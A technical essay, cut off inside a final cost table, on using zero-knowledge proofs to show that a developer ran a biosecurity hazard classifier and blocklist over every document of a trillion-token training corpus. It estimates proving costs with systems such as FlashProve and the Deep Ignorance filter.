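# Proving that a hazard classifier was run on every document of a trillion-token training corpus

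## What would have to be proved, and to whom

Developers train large language models on a corpus of text too large for anyone to read. It includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and a small part of it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by explaining how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Developers can remove this material before training so that the model doesn't learn it. They usually do this with a classifier, a smaller neural network that scores one document at a time, and drop every document that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

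When a company announces that it filtered its data, outsiders can't tell whether it ran the classifier on the whole corpus, ran it on only a tenth before training began, or set a threshold so lenient that nearly everything passed. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might help. It lets one party convince another that a computation gave a stated result without handing over the data that went in. Researchers have built such proofs for single runs of neural networks, but filtering a corpus is more like a billion runs, and it is far from obvious whether a developer should prove them one at a time or make a single claim about all of them.

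### The developer, the verifier and their secrets

The developer, who makes the proof, is the prover, and whoever checks it is the verifier. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, have in mind regulators such as the authorities under the European Union's AI Act. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, consider states that sign an agreement on advanced AI but do not trust one another. They include data-content filters among the claims that such a regime should be able to check, along with the amount of computing power a training run used. At present, enforcement relies on the trainer's own reports.

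An alternative to a proof is to let an auditor into the building to run the classifier again. This is the better choice when both sides trust the auditor with the corpus, because it takes only one more run of the classifier, and every known proof takes far more computation than that. A proof is worth the extra computation when no such auditor exists, as between rival governments, or when the verifier is the general public.

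The developer wants to hide the documents, the classifier's weights (the numbers the network learned in training) and its verdicts. Some documents are licensed, the selection is a trade secret, and the removed documents are assumed to be dangerous to share. Anyone who had the weights could reword a hazardous document until it scored below the threshold, then post it online for the next crawl. A list of the flagged documents would show people where to find hazardous text online. The threshold is the one item the verifier can hardly do without, because the classifier would flag nothing if the threshold were absurdly high.

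Secrets can also leak through a proof's size, its arrival time or a failure to produce it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the responses of commercial language models, requires that none of these depend on anything secret. Proofs about a corpus need the same protection. If longer documents have longer proofs, the proof sizes reveal the length of every document, which may be enough to identify some of them.

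### The terms

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. To commit to a document, a developer appends a random 32-byte string and puts both through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. This fingerprint is the commitment. It is binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different document that matches it, and hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the document from it. Without the random string, anyone who suspected that a certain web page was in the corpus could hash the page and look for a match.

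A Merkle root is a commitment to many items. With four documents, the developer hashes each to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, then hashes h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, and finally hashes the two results together to get the root. To open the third document, the developer shows it along with h4 and the combined hash of the first pair, and the verifier recomputes the root from these. A tree over a billion documents has 30 levels, so an opening takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

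The witness is everything hidden that the prover must account for. If the public claim is that 391 is a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, the witness is the pair 17 and 23. For a neural network, the witness contains the weights, the input and every intermediate result, so it gets big. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a proof of a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights that allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time.

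Soundness means that the verifier almost never accepts a false statement, and the soundness error is the chance that she does. In an old illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that the prover says differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of twenty right guesses in a row is about one in a million. An error that small can still be too high when it applies to each document in a large corpus, because a cheat who submitted a billion false proofs could expect about a thousand to pass.

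Real systems therefore aim for a much lower soundness error. They also need one because, in practice, the prover derives each challenge itself by hashing the messages sent so far. This produces a file that anyone can check later, but it also lets a dishonest prover retry in private as often as its computing power allows. Solberg (2026) reports a soundness error of 2^-103 for *Sable*, a system for proving the output of language models. A dishonest prover that computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most Q times that figure, so even 2^70 hashes leave a chance of less than one in eight billion.

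The two balls also illustrate zero knowledge, because the verifier is convinced that the colours differ without learning what they are. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement.

A proof can also be succinct, which means it is much shorter than the computation and quicker to check. One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) takes about 5 × 10^13 arithmetic operations. zkLLM, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues tabulate, proves such a pass with a file of less than 200 kilobytes. A succinct proof is not necessarily zero-knowledge. Sable's proofs are not, and Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 of them could recover every weight of the model. That does no harm if the model is open, but a developer who published such proofs for a billion documents would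 reveal a secret classifier almost at once.

### From a neural network to equations

Proof systems work on whole numbers in a finite field, which here means arithmetic modulo a prime. For example, 60 + 50 is 9 modulo 101. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, with rounding at every step, and the same network can give slightly different results on the same input when the hardware adds the numbers in a different order. A proof needs one right answer, so the developer first has to turn the classifier into an exact integer function, in which every rounding step follows a fixed rule.

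In a finite field, an equation can hold modulo the prime but fail for ordinary integers, and a prover could use this to pass off a wrong result. Solberg works modulo a prime just above 2 billion and has to show that both sides of each equation stay within range. The margin is small because a single sum inside the model can reach 2^29, about a quarter of the prime.

Song objects to integer versions in general because they are not what the provider runs. On long texts and near ties, their outputs drift from those of the floating-point model, so an honest provider may be unable to prove its own output. This objection is serious for a chatbot with customers waiting, but weaker for a filter, which runs offline and only once per corpus. The developer can use the integer version itself to decide which documents to remove, and measure beforehand whether it misses more hazards than the original.

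Most of the work in a network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. A toy case shows how. Let

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

and suppose that the prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 11. (They do: 0 + 2 + 3 + 6.) All arithmetic is modulo 101.

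1. The prover adds up over y only and sends what is left, the line s(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4. The claim shrinks to a smaller one: with x fixed at 4, the sum over y must be s(4) = 23.
3. The prover sends g(4, y) = 7y + 8. The verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23 and picks another random number, say 10, which leaves the claim that g(4, 10) = 78.
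4. The verifier evaluates g at this one point and gets 8 + 30 + 40 = 78.

If the prover claims 12 instead, the line in step 1 has to satisfy s(0) + s(1) = 12, so it cannot be the true line. Two different lines meet in at most one point. Unless the verifier's random number lands on that point, the prover carries a false claim into the next round, where the same argument applies. For a sum over n variables, with a polynomial of degree at most d in each, the chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most nd divided by the size of the field, which here is 2/101. Sable draws these random numbers from an extended field with about 2^124 elements.

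For a matrix product Y = XW, the prover and verifier treat each table of numbers as a polynomial that takes the table's values at points made of zeros and ones. The verifier picks a random pair (a, b), and the claim becomes

Y(a, b) = sum over k of X(a, k) × W(k, b).

Suppose X has a row of 1,024 numbers for each of 1,000 tokens, and W is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of weights. Multiplying them takes about a billion multiplications. The sumcheck takes ten rounds. The prover's extra work grows with the number of entries in X and W, which is about two million, and the prover can share part of that work between documents that use the same W. At the end, the verifier needs one value of X and one of W, which the prover opens from the commitments.

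Between the multiplications a network applies functions that are not sums of products, such as exponentials and square roots. Written as equations these are so unwieldy that, according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a proof system for neural networks, they often become the dominant cost. The way round this is a lookup: everyone agrees on a table of correct input and output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair used in the computation is in the table. One common method compares two sums of fractions at a random number Z. If the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the computation used 3, 5 and 3, then

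1/(Z−3) + 1/(Z−5) + 1/(Z−3) = 2/(Z−3) + 0/(Z−4) + 1/(Z−5).

An illegitimate 9 would add 1/(Z−9) on the left, with no matching term on the right. But if the prime is p, then p copies of the same wrong value add up to p/(Z−9), which is zero in the field, so a single check must cover fewer than p lookups. With Sable's prime, a billion documents would exceed that limit at three lookups each, and a real network makes far more per document. Solberg avoids this by splitting the lookups into chunks.

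### The two statements

C is the classifier, expressed as an exact integer function that includes its weights. C(d) is the score of document d, and t is the threshold.

The per-document proof has as its public part a commitment to a document, a commitment to a classifier, the threshold and a verdict. The prover shows:

*I know a document d and a classifier C that open these two commitments, and C(d) < t if the verdict is "keep", C(d) ≥ t if it is "remove".*

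This has the same structure as a proof of inference, which most existing systems produce, except that the output is a verdict instead of a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes such a proof as committing to a model and then proving that each response came from that model.

The aggregate statement has a different public part: the number of documents n, the Merkle root of the whole corpus, the Merkle root of the retained corpus, the commitment to the classifier, and the threshold. The prover shows:

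*I know documents d1, …, dn and a classifier C such that the i-th leaf of the corpus tree is a commitment to di for every i from 1 to n, C opens the classifier's commitment, and the leaves of the retained tree are exactly those leaves i for which C(di) < t, in the same order.*

In the aggregate statement, the verdicts are part of the witness, so a verifier learns that the sorting was correct and need not learn the verdict on any document, whereas a per-document proof makes the verdict on a particular leaf public. Per-document proofs establish the aggregate statement only if someone also checks that every leaf has a proof, that all the proofs use the same classifier and threshold, and that the developer built the retained corpus from the right leaves. Binding the claim to every document in this way is a separate problem.

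Solberg's definition of the statement to be proved includes the rule for where a reply must stop, since otherwise a server could cut an answer short and still have a valid proof. Likewise, if the statement for a filter does not specify that C reads the whole document, or how a long one is to be split, the developer can score only a harmless first paragraph. Solberg's verifier also converts the text into tokens herself, which is impossible when the text is secret. Either the proof has to cover that conversion, or the corpus tree has to hold tokens, which causes problems if the classifier and the trained model split text into tokens differently.

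An integer classifier may also be undefined on a few inputs, where some intermediate value leaves its range. In Sable, an honest prover then has to give up. If that happened to one document in a million, a billion-document corpus would have a thousand documents without a proof, and a statement about *every* document would fail. The simplest fix is to prove a weaker claim. If the verifier worries only about hazards left in the corpus, the developer can prove that every retained document scores below t and discard any document for which it cannot prove this. This requires no commitment to the unfiltered corpus. However, the verifier no longer learns how many documents were removed, and a regulator would want to know if the filter removed almost nothing.

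### A reference corpus and three costs

To compare proof systems on the same workload, let the reference corpus have 10^12 tokens in 10^9 documents of 1,000 tokens each, about 4 terabytes of text, and let the classifier have 400 million parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, running the classifier on the whole corpus takes roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, which would take weeks on a single modern GPU or a few hours on a modest cluster.

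Three costs decide whether a proof is practical.

Prover time is the machine time that the developer spends on the proof. The proving overhead is prover time divided by the time of the plain computation. It is 41 to 50 for Sable, and Xia and colleagues cite a proof of one fine-tuning step with an overhead of about 1,000. If a proof took one GPU-second per document, the reference corpus would need 32 GPU-years.

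Proof size is the amount of data the developer has to store and send. A document in the reference corpus is about 4 kilobytes. If each one came with a 200-kilobyte proof, which is small by the standards of the field, the proofs would take up 200 terabytes, fifty times the size of the corpus.

The verifier also needs time to check the proofs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that *zkLLMPoT*, a system for auditing trained models, verifies a proof in under half a second. At half a second each, a billion proofs would take 16 years to check on one machine. The verifier can split the work across machines, and proofs for a smaller model might be quicker to check, but the classifier itself needs only a few weeks to run. A proof that is succinct relative to a 13-billion-parameter model can be more work to check than a small classifier is to run. In that case, the proof's only advantage over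 rerunning the classifier is that the documents stay secret.

### What neither statement covers

Both statements are about arithmetic, so either could be true of a classifier that scores every document zero. The verifier could not detect this by inspecting the weights, because they are secret. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test data, then proves how the model performs on that data. An auditor could partly address the problem by testing the classifier in the same way, with a batch of hazardous and harmless documents that the developer had no chance to prepare for.

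Somebody has to decide which of those test documents are hazardous, and human judgment cannot be written out as equations. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment. They show that, in a standard idealised model, no zero-knowledge proof system can cover all such computations, even if the prover and verifier can both run much longer than the computation itself. This obstacle disappears if the source cryptographically signs each answer. Biologists could therefore sign their labels, and the developer could prove that the classifier agrees with, say, 95% of them, though not that the labels are correct.

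The other gap is between the committed corpus and the one that the developer trains on. A developer could filter a billion documents correctly, prove it, and then train on something else. Balan and colleagues describe AI development as a chain in which each step's input must be exactly the previous step's output, and in 2025 they knew of no system that proved the whole chain. Training is the hard step to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as "long-running, stateful, often randomized, and orders of magnitude more complex" than a single run of a model. zkLLMPoT avoids this difficulty by testing only the finished model, so it gives no evidence about the training data.

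Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to close the gap by having the trainer publish the Merkle root of the dataset before training and then answer random challenges during the run. Because the trainer alone could produce consistent commitments for a run that never took place, they also propose putting an auditor's device on the cables between the machines to record the actual traffic. They estimate that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning after the main training run, another stage at which a model can learn from text that has not been through a filter.

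## The computation itself: the Deep Ignorance filter

The resources needed for a proof depend on the computation it covers, but most developers don't publish their filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data. They found both word lists and trained classifiers, used mostly against toxic language, but for most models they found no script that would let an outsider repeat the filtering.

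In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published a filter meant to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens in 499 million documents, about half the size of the reference corpus and with nearly the same average document length. As a stand-in for the dangerous biology, they used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about virology, genetic engineering and similar subjects. Its questions are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The test's makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers on these topics and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples.

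### The pipeline, step by step

The main part of the training text was 500 billion tokens of web pages, in 410 million documents. The other 50 billion tokens, in 89 million documents, were for a final phase called annealing, in which the developer trains on better and more specialised text. Half of the annealing text was web pages, and the rest included scientific abstracts, Wikipedia articles, and questions with answers.

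The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. The team had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, go through 15,231 of the hazard-related papers and pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then judged each term again individually, and the team dropped terms that were too common in general biology. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "bioinformatics". A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training set, as did 91.58% of documents in the main part and 90.64% in the annealing part.

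On labelled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the hazard-related ones, but only about half of the documents it flagged were hazard-related (44% or 58%, depending on the test set). False positives are more acceptable than misses in a first stage, because the second stage can still clear a harmless document but is never run on one that the blocklist didn't flag.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter network that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is hazard-related. If a document is too long to read at once, the program splits it into chunks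 and removes the whole document when any chunk's probability exceeds the threshold.

Deep Ignorance sets the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removes any document that the classifier rates as more than about 1% likely to be hazard-related. This removed 4.96% of the annealing documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier removed only 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the main part of the training data.

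Most of the annealing documents the filters removed were scientific papers, typically in biomedicine, public health and virology. But random samples also included a report on oil prices that mentioned a new Covid variant, an article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about hiding source code. The team concedes that its filters probably have a high false positive rate.

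Filtering lowered the models' scores on tests of hazardous biology knowledge. On WMDP-Bio questions that a model can't easily guess from the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones between 34% and 37%, where chance is 25%. In a harder format, in which the model never sees the options side by side, scores fell from 36% to about chance. Average scores on general tests barely changed. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering is only a partial defence, though, because the models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

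### What the filter costs without a proof

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering both parts of the corpus with both stages of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Most of that went into building the filter, which involved rewriting papers, labelling web pages and training the classifier. Running the classifier over the corpus took 7.7 × 10^19 operations, or about 0.25% of the computation used for training. Only these classifier runs and the keyword search need a proof, because the statement to be proved takes the classifier as given.

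The filtering run occupied 80 H100 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The classifier's passes would have needed only 38 GPU-hours at the speed the team's GPUs reached during training. The GPUs were probably idle for much of the run, perhaps while CPUs did the keyword search. Any figure for proving overhead therefore depends on which run is the baseline. A proof that takes 1,000 times as long as running the classifier at training speed would take only about 13 times as long as the actual run.

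At two operations per parameter per token, the estimated 7.7 × 10^19 operations correspond to about 97 billion tokens, nearly 18% of the corpus. The blocklist sent fewer than 9% of the documents to the classifier, so if the estimate is right, those documents are about twice as long as the average. That is plausible, since a longer text has more chances to contain two of the blocklist's terms.

### Other filters on the same corpus

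If a developer applies this filter to the reference corpus and the blocklist releases the same share as in the main part, 915.8 million documents skip the classifier and 84.2 million reach it. Without the blocklist, all 10^9 would reach it, nearly twelve times as many. In a real corpus, the reduction in computation might be closer to sixfold because of the longer documents. The table uses the reference corpus, where every document has 1,000 tokens.

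| Filter | Documents searched for blocked terms | Documents read by a neural network | Operations in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 10^9 | none | none |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 10^9 | 84.2 million | 6.7 × 10^19 |
| Classifier on every document | none | 10^9 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Token-level filter | none | 10^9 | about 9 × 10^20 |

The last row refers to a newer design. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that classifies each token separately, so that a document can lose one dangerous passage and keep the rest. The paper uses medical knowledge as its test case and compares the filter with a classifier that keeps or drops whole documents. That classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

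In the largest experiment, which used models of 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering reduced the model's medical ability to that of a model trained without filtering on a thirtieth of the computation. Replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder reduced it to that of a model trained on less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

Deep Ignorance reports 224 million parameters for its final classifier, which combines a model that reads left to right, another that reads right to left, and a simple classifier on top of both. An earlier version used two models with 61 million parameters each, so the 224 million probably counts only one of the two models, which would make the total about 448 million. The classifier reads 1,024 tokens at a time. Running it therefore takes about as much computation as running the reference classifier on every document, but it produces 10^12 verdicts instead of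 10^9.

A first stage would save little here because only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so even a perfect blocklist could exempt no more than that from the next stage. The share would surely be larger for a narrower subject such as biological weapons.

Token-level filtering also changes what the developer has to prove. When a filter drops whole documents, the commitments to the remaining ones can go into the retained tree unchanged. When it replaces tokens inside a document, that document needs a new commitment and a proof that the new text matches the old except at the flagged positions. Rathi and Radford also tried a version that leaves the text intact and has the training program ignore the flagged tokens when it updates the model. A proof about the corpus can't show that this was done, because the hazardous text is still there and the filtering happens during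 training.

### What the cascade means for a proof

In an ordinary program, the blocklist saves work because the documents it releases skip the classifier. In a proof, if the developer uses one fixed set of equations for every document, those equations have to include the whole classifier, even for documents the blocklist releases. To keep the saving, the developer has to sort the documents into two groups and prove a different claim about each.

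A document may stay in the training set if it contains fewer than two blocked terms or if the classifier passes it, so the prover needs to prove only one of the two. This means proving the term count for the 915.8 million released documents and the classifier's score for the escalated documents that it passes. To prove the score, the prover can use the log-odds, which are the network's raw output before its last step, instead of computing the probability, because a probability above 0.0105 is the same as log-odds above about −4.55.

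If the verifier also wants to know that the developer removed nothing without cause, each removed document needs a proof that it contains two terms and that one of its chunks exceeds the threshold. The prover can easily show that the terms are present by pointing to two places in the hidden text. Proving that a document contains fewer than two terms is harder, because the proof has to account for every character. The prover has to do this for more than 90% of the corpus.

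If each document has its own proof, sorting the documents into groups reveals more than the verdicts, because the type of claim proved about each document shows whether it is likely to contain technical biology. An aggregate statement need only reveal the size of each group, and padding could obscure those sizes.

### Proving that a text contains too few blocked terms

An Aho-Corasick automaton is the standard way to search a text for thousands of terms at once. It reads one character at a time, and its state records the longest beginning of a listed term that matches the end of the text read so far. Suppose the list contains "toxin" and "oxide", and the text is "toxide". After four letters the state is "toxi". The next letter, d, doesn't continue "toxin", but "oxi" is also the beginning of "oxide", so the automaton moves to the state "oxid" without rereading anything and completes the term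 when it reads the e.

To prove the search, the prover shows that each step from one state to the next is in the table of allowed steps. Raymond, Evers and colleagues did this for virus scanning in *Efficient Zero Knowledge for Regular Language*. Their patterns were 110,692 strings from the scanner ClamAV, which gave an automaton with 19 million states. They searched 2,479 program files from a Linux system, 747 megabytes in total, and proved that no file contained any of the patterns.

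Their proof needs 124 equations per byte of text: 30 for the automaton, 34 for encrypting and hashing the text, and 60 for removing repeats from the list of steps before the prover checks it against the table. The whole job took 54 hours on four large servers and cost $1,350. They then merged 2,954 proofs into a single 1.96-megabyte proof that a verifier can check in 6.5 seconds.

The released documents of the reference corpus total about 3.7 terabytes. At the same rate, the four servers would take 30 years to prove them, at a cost of $6.6 million, or 0.7 cents per document. These figures date from 2023, and part of the cost would fall. A blocklist of 6,178 terms needs an automaton of perhaps 100,000 states, and much of the proving time for small files came from the size of the automaton. A 64-kilobyte file took 38 seconds, while a one-megabyte file, sixteen times as long, took 94. Packing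 about 260 documents into each proof would therefore save money, with a marker between documents so that no term could match across two of them. If every megabyte took 94 seconds, the total cost would fall to about $2.3 million.

*Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) uses a different design and gives a similar figure. It proves whether a committed document matches a pattern, and its prover can skip the parts of a text that the pattern makes irrelevant. This made it possible to prove facts about a DNA sequence of 32 million characters in about half a minute. The prover can't skip any text when checking a blocklist, so the closest test is one on a 1,000-character email with a pattern that resembled most of the text, which took about nine seconds on a 16-core machine. If the time grows in proportion to length, a 4,000-character document would take up to ten minutes of processor time,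 compared with about eight at the average rate of Raymond and colleagues.

Newer work doesn't obviously change this. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) uses rolling hashes, which are fingerprints that a program can update with little computation as it moves along the text. Building a Merkle tree of the patterns took nearly four minutes but only had to be done once, and each later proof took under two minutes. For plain string matching, the number of equations still grew almost in proportion to the length of the input. Much of this research, including *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (2026), deals with emails, which are far smaller than a training corpus.

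Raymond and colleagues prove that a text contains no pattern at all, whereas the blocklist allows one term. The prover would therefore have to carry a counter along the text, which should add only a few equations per byte. Someone must first define the threshold and the counting rules. O'Brien and colleagues mostly describe the limit as "two or more" terms, but once write "more than two". Someone must also decide whether the same term counts twice, whether "virus" inside a longer word counts, and how to treat capital letters. These choices are ordinarily details of the code, but in a proof they are part of the claim, and a developer who chose the lenient reading every time could release many more documents.

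Raymond et al. and Angel et al. both assume that the verifier knows the patterns, which here means the blocklist. Publishing the blocklist would let the verifier judge whether it is sensible, but it would also show anyone trying to evade the filter which words to misspell. Publishing the classifier's weights carries the same risk of evasion.

### Whether the blocklist still pays

Before any proof is added, the keyword search is so cheap that O'Brien and colleagues leave it out of their estimate. With a proof it becomes a major expense. Let s be the cost of proving the keyword search on one document and c the cost of proving the classifier on it. If the developer proves only that each retained document was allowed to stay, and for simplicity the classifier passes everything it sees, the cost per document is

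0.9158 s + 0.0842 c with the blocklist, and c without it.

The blocklist lowers the total only if s is less than c. At the rates above, s is between 0.25 and 0.7 cents, which buys three to nine seconds of GPU time if a GPU costs $3 an hour. A developer who could prove the classifier on a document faster than that should drop the blocklist and prove the classifier on all 10^9 documents. This would also make the filter slightly stricter, because the classifier would run on documents that the blocklist now lets through.

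A developer could instead use the blocklist alone. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing every document with two or more blocked terms. The resulting model did about as badly on the hazard-related questions as the models trained on classifier-filtered data, and it averaged only half a point lower than the unfiltered model on general tests. This filter requires no proof about a neural network, so there are no secret weights to protect or rounding rules to agree on. However, it would discard 84.2 million documents from the reference corpus, many of them harmless biology and medicine, a large loss for a developer who wants the model to be useful to doctors and biologists.

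## One proof per document: FlashProve

The blocklist is no longer worthwhile once a prover needs less than three to nine seconds of GPU time to prove that the classifier was run on one document, and a system called FlashProve may already be that fast. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it as open-source software in November 2026. Song, who designed a rival system, calls FlashProve the most efficient one known for full zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's output.

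FlashProve lets users of an online language model check that a reply came from the advertised model rather than a cheaper one that a routing service substituted. Each request gets its own proof. A developer could use the same method on a training corpus by treating each document as a request and the classifier's verdict as the reply.

### How FlashProve makes a proof

The provider first replaces the model with an integer version that uses lookup tables for exponentials and similar functions. Its arithmetic is modulo a prime just below 2^64, which leaves far more room for large sums than the 31-bit prime in Sable. According to Solberg, the integer version's first choice for the next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A verdict with only two options would probably change less often than a choice among thousands of tokens, but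 a developer would have to measure this, especially for documents near the threshold.

The provider then commits to the integer weights using an error-correcting code. To encode a list of numbers, it treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at more points than there are coefficients. For example, the numbers 5 and 3 become the line 5 + 3x, whose values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 11, 14 and 17. The provider puts these values into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If it later calculates with a different pair of numbers, the new line meets the old one in at most one point, so at least three of the four values are wrong. A verifier who opens a few random positions is therefore likely to notice the change. The method relies only on hash functions, so Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers, which is useful if the proofs must remain convincing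 for decades.

The prover runs after the model has replied. Since it already has the prompt and the reply, it can process the whole text in one pass, and it handles requests in batches. It loads the weights from ordinary memory one layer at a time, so a single 80-gigabyte GPU is enough even for a very large model. A developer could likewise filter the corpus first and make the proofs later, on whatever GPUs were free.

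### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 16 billion of those parameters. The prover's work depends mainly on that smaller number.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proved about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes and produced a 6.5-megabyte file for users to download. Each proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens was 18.78 megabytes. Checking it took 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads. Because the extra threads save so little time, checking many proofs would be faster with one proof per thread.

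The speed of 110 tokens a second is for batches of 24 requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) also reports 17.41 tokens a second for a single request and 123.31 for a batch of 64, though batches that large are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card. At these speeds, a single request of 1,024 tokens takes 59 seconds, and a batch of 24 such requests takes about 221. These two times fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. In a batch of 24, the fixed time adds only about 2 seconds per request, so larger batches can't save much more.

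This is still a large advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only proof for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a standard program for running language models. At the heaviest load Anthropic tested, it used 94 times as much, because vLLM uses the hardware more efficiently when it processes many requests at once. The figure of 94 is the better guide for a corpus, because nobody is waiting for an answer and a developer would therefore run the plain filter at full load.

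### From a reply to a verdict

Under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks a single token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the given text. Solberg points out that the system doesn't check random sampling and that a reply cut short passes as a complete one. Both are weaknesses for a chatbot, but neither affects a filter, which outputs only "keep" or "remove".

Picking the likelier of two outputs is the same as using a threshold of 50%, but Deep Ignorance removes a document when the log-odds exceed about −4.55. The developer can apply this lower threshold by adding 4.55 to the "remove" output before comparing the two. This constant has to be public, like any threshold, so the developer can't include it in the secret weights.

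FlashProve suits token-level filtering less well, because that filtering needs a verdict on every token. FlashProve has an optional policy that checks each token of a stored reply, but the check is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice.

FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens. The documents in the reference corpus just fit within this limit, but a real corpus contains many longer ones, which the developer would have to split. If each part needs its own proof, a corpus of 10^12 tokens in 10^9 documents would need at most about two billion proofs, however long the individual documents are.

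Hiding the documents would require a bigger change. FlashProve hides the weights but can include the full prompt in the statement, because the person who checks a reply is normally the user who wrote the prompt. The verifier of a training corpus isn't supposed to see the documents, so the developer would have to move each document into the witness and prove that the hidden tokens are the ones in a particular leaf of the corpus tree. Without this link, the developer could score one harmless document a billion times and present the proofs as evidence about its corpus. Song's FlashProve-Next already ties hidden prompts to a commitment in a similar way.

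The link should add little proving time. The prover has to hash the document inside the proof, and 1,000 tokens at four bytes each fill about 63 blocks of a common hash function, BLAKE3. Solberg needs 2.8 microseconds per block for the main part of such a proof, or about 0.2 milliseconds per document. That figure comes from a different GPU and proof system, but even a hundred times as much would be small beside the nine seconds FlashProve spends on 1,024 tokens of Maverick. The path from the leaf to the Merkle root can stay outside the proof because it contains only hashes.

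### A billion proofs

If a developer used a classifier as large as Maverick on the reference corpus, generating the proofs would take about 2.6 million GPU-hours. The proofs would take up 19 petabytes, nearly 5,000 times as much as the text, and transferring them over a 10-gigabit connection would take almost six months. Each proof would take 21 seconds to check, so checking them all would take 5.8 million core-hours, or 24 days on 10,000 cores.

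Checking the proofs would cost about $230,000 at four cents per core-hour, which is more than running the classifier would cost. At a proving overhead of 94, the classifier run alone would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or some $80,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Batching doesn't reduce the checking cost, because it shares out the prover's work but still leaves one proof per document to send and check.

The verifier can check each proof as it arrives, delete it, and tick off the document on a list, so she doesn't have to store 19 petabytes of proofs. At one bit per document, the list takes up 125 megabytes. But if a second verifier doesn't trust the first, someone has to store the proofs or make them again.

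The reference classifier has 400 million parameters, a fortieth of the 16 billion that Maverick uses per token. The most favourable assumption is that all the resources needed for a proof shrink in the same proportion. This is probably too optimistic, because a prover has to account for the intermediate results as well as the weights. In a network of fixed depth, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, but most of the intermediate results grow only in proportion to the width. A network as deep as Maverick with a fortieth of the weights would be about a sixth as wide, so it would have about a sixth as many intermediate results.

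Proof size and checking time should fall even less. When Solberg proved a longer text with Sable, the witness grew 5.4-fold, but the proofs grew only 2.6-fold and the checking time roughly doubled. If FlashProve behaves similarly, a witness one-sixth the size would shrink the proofs to a little over a third of their size and more than halve the checking time.

| Cost for 10^9 documents | Classifier the size of Maverick | 400 million parameters, all costs fall fortyfold | 400 million parameters, sixfold smaller witness |
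|---|---|---|---|
| Proving | 2.6 million GPU-hours | 64,000 GPU-hours | 410,000 GPU-hours |
| Proofs | 19 PB | 0.47 PB | about 7 PB |
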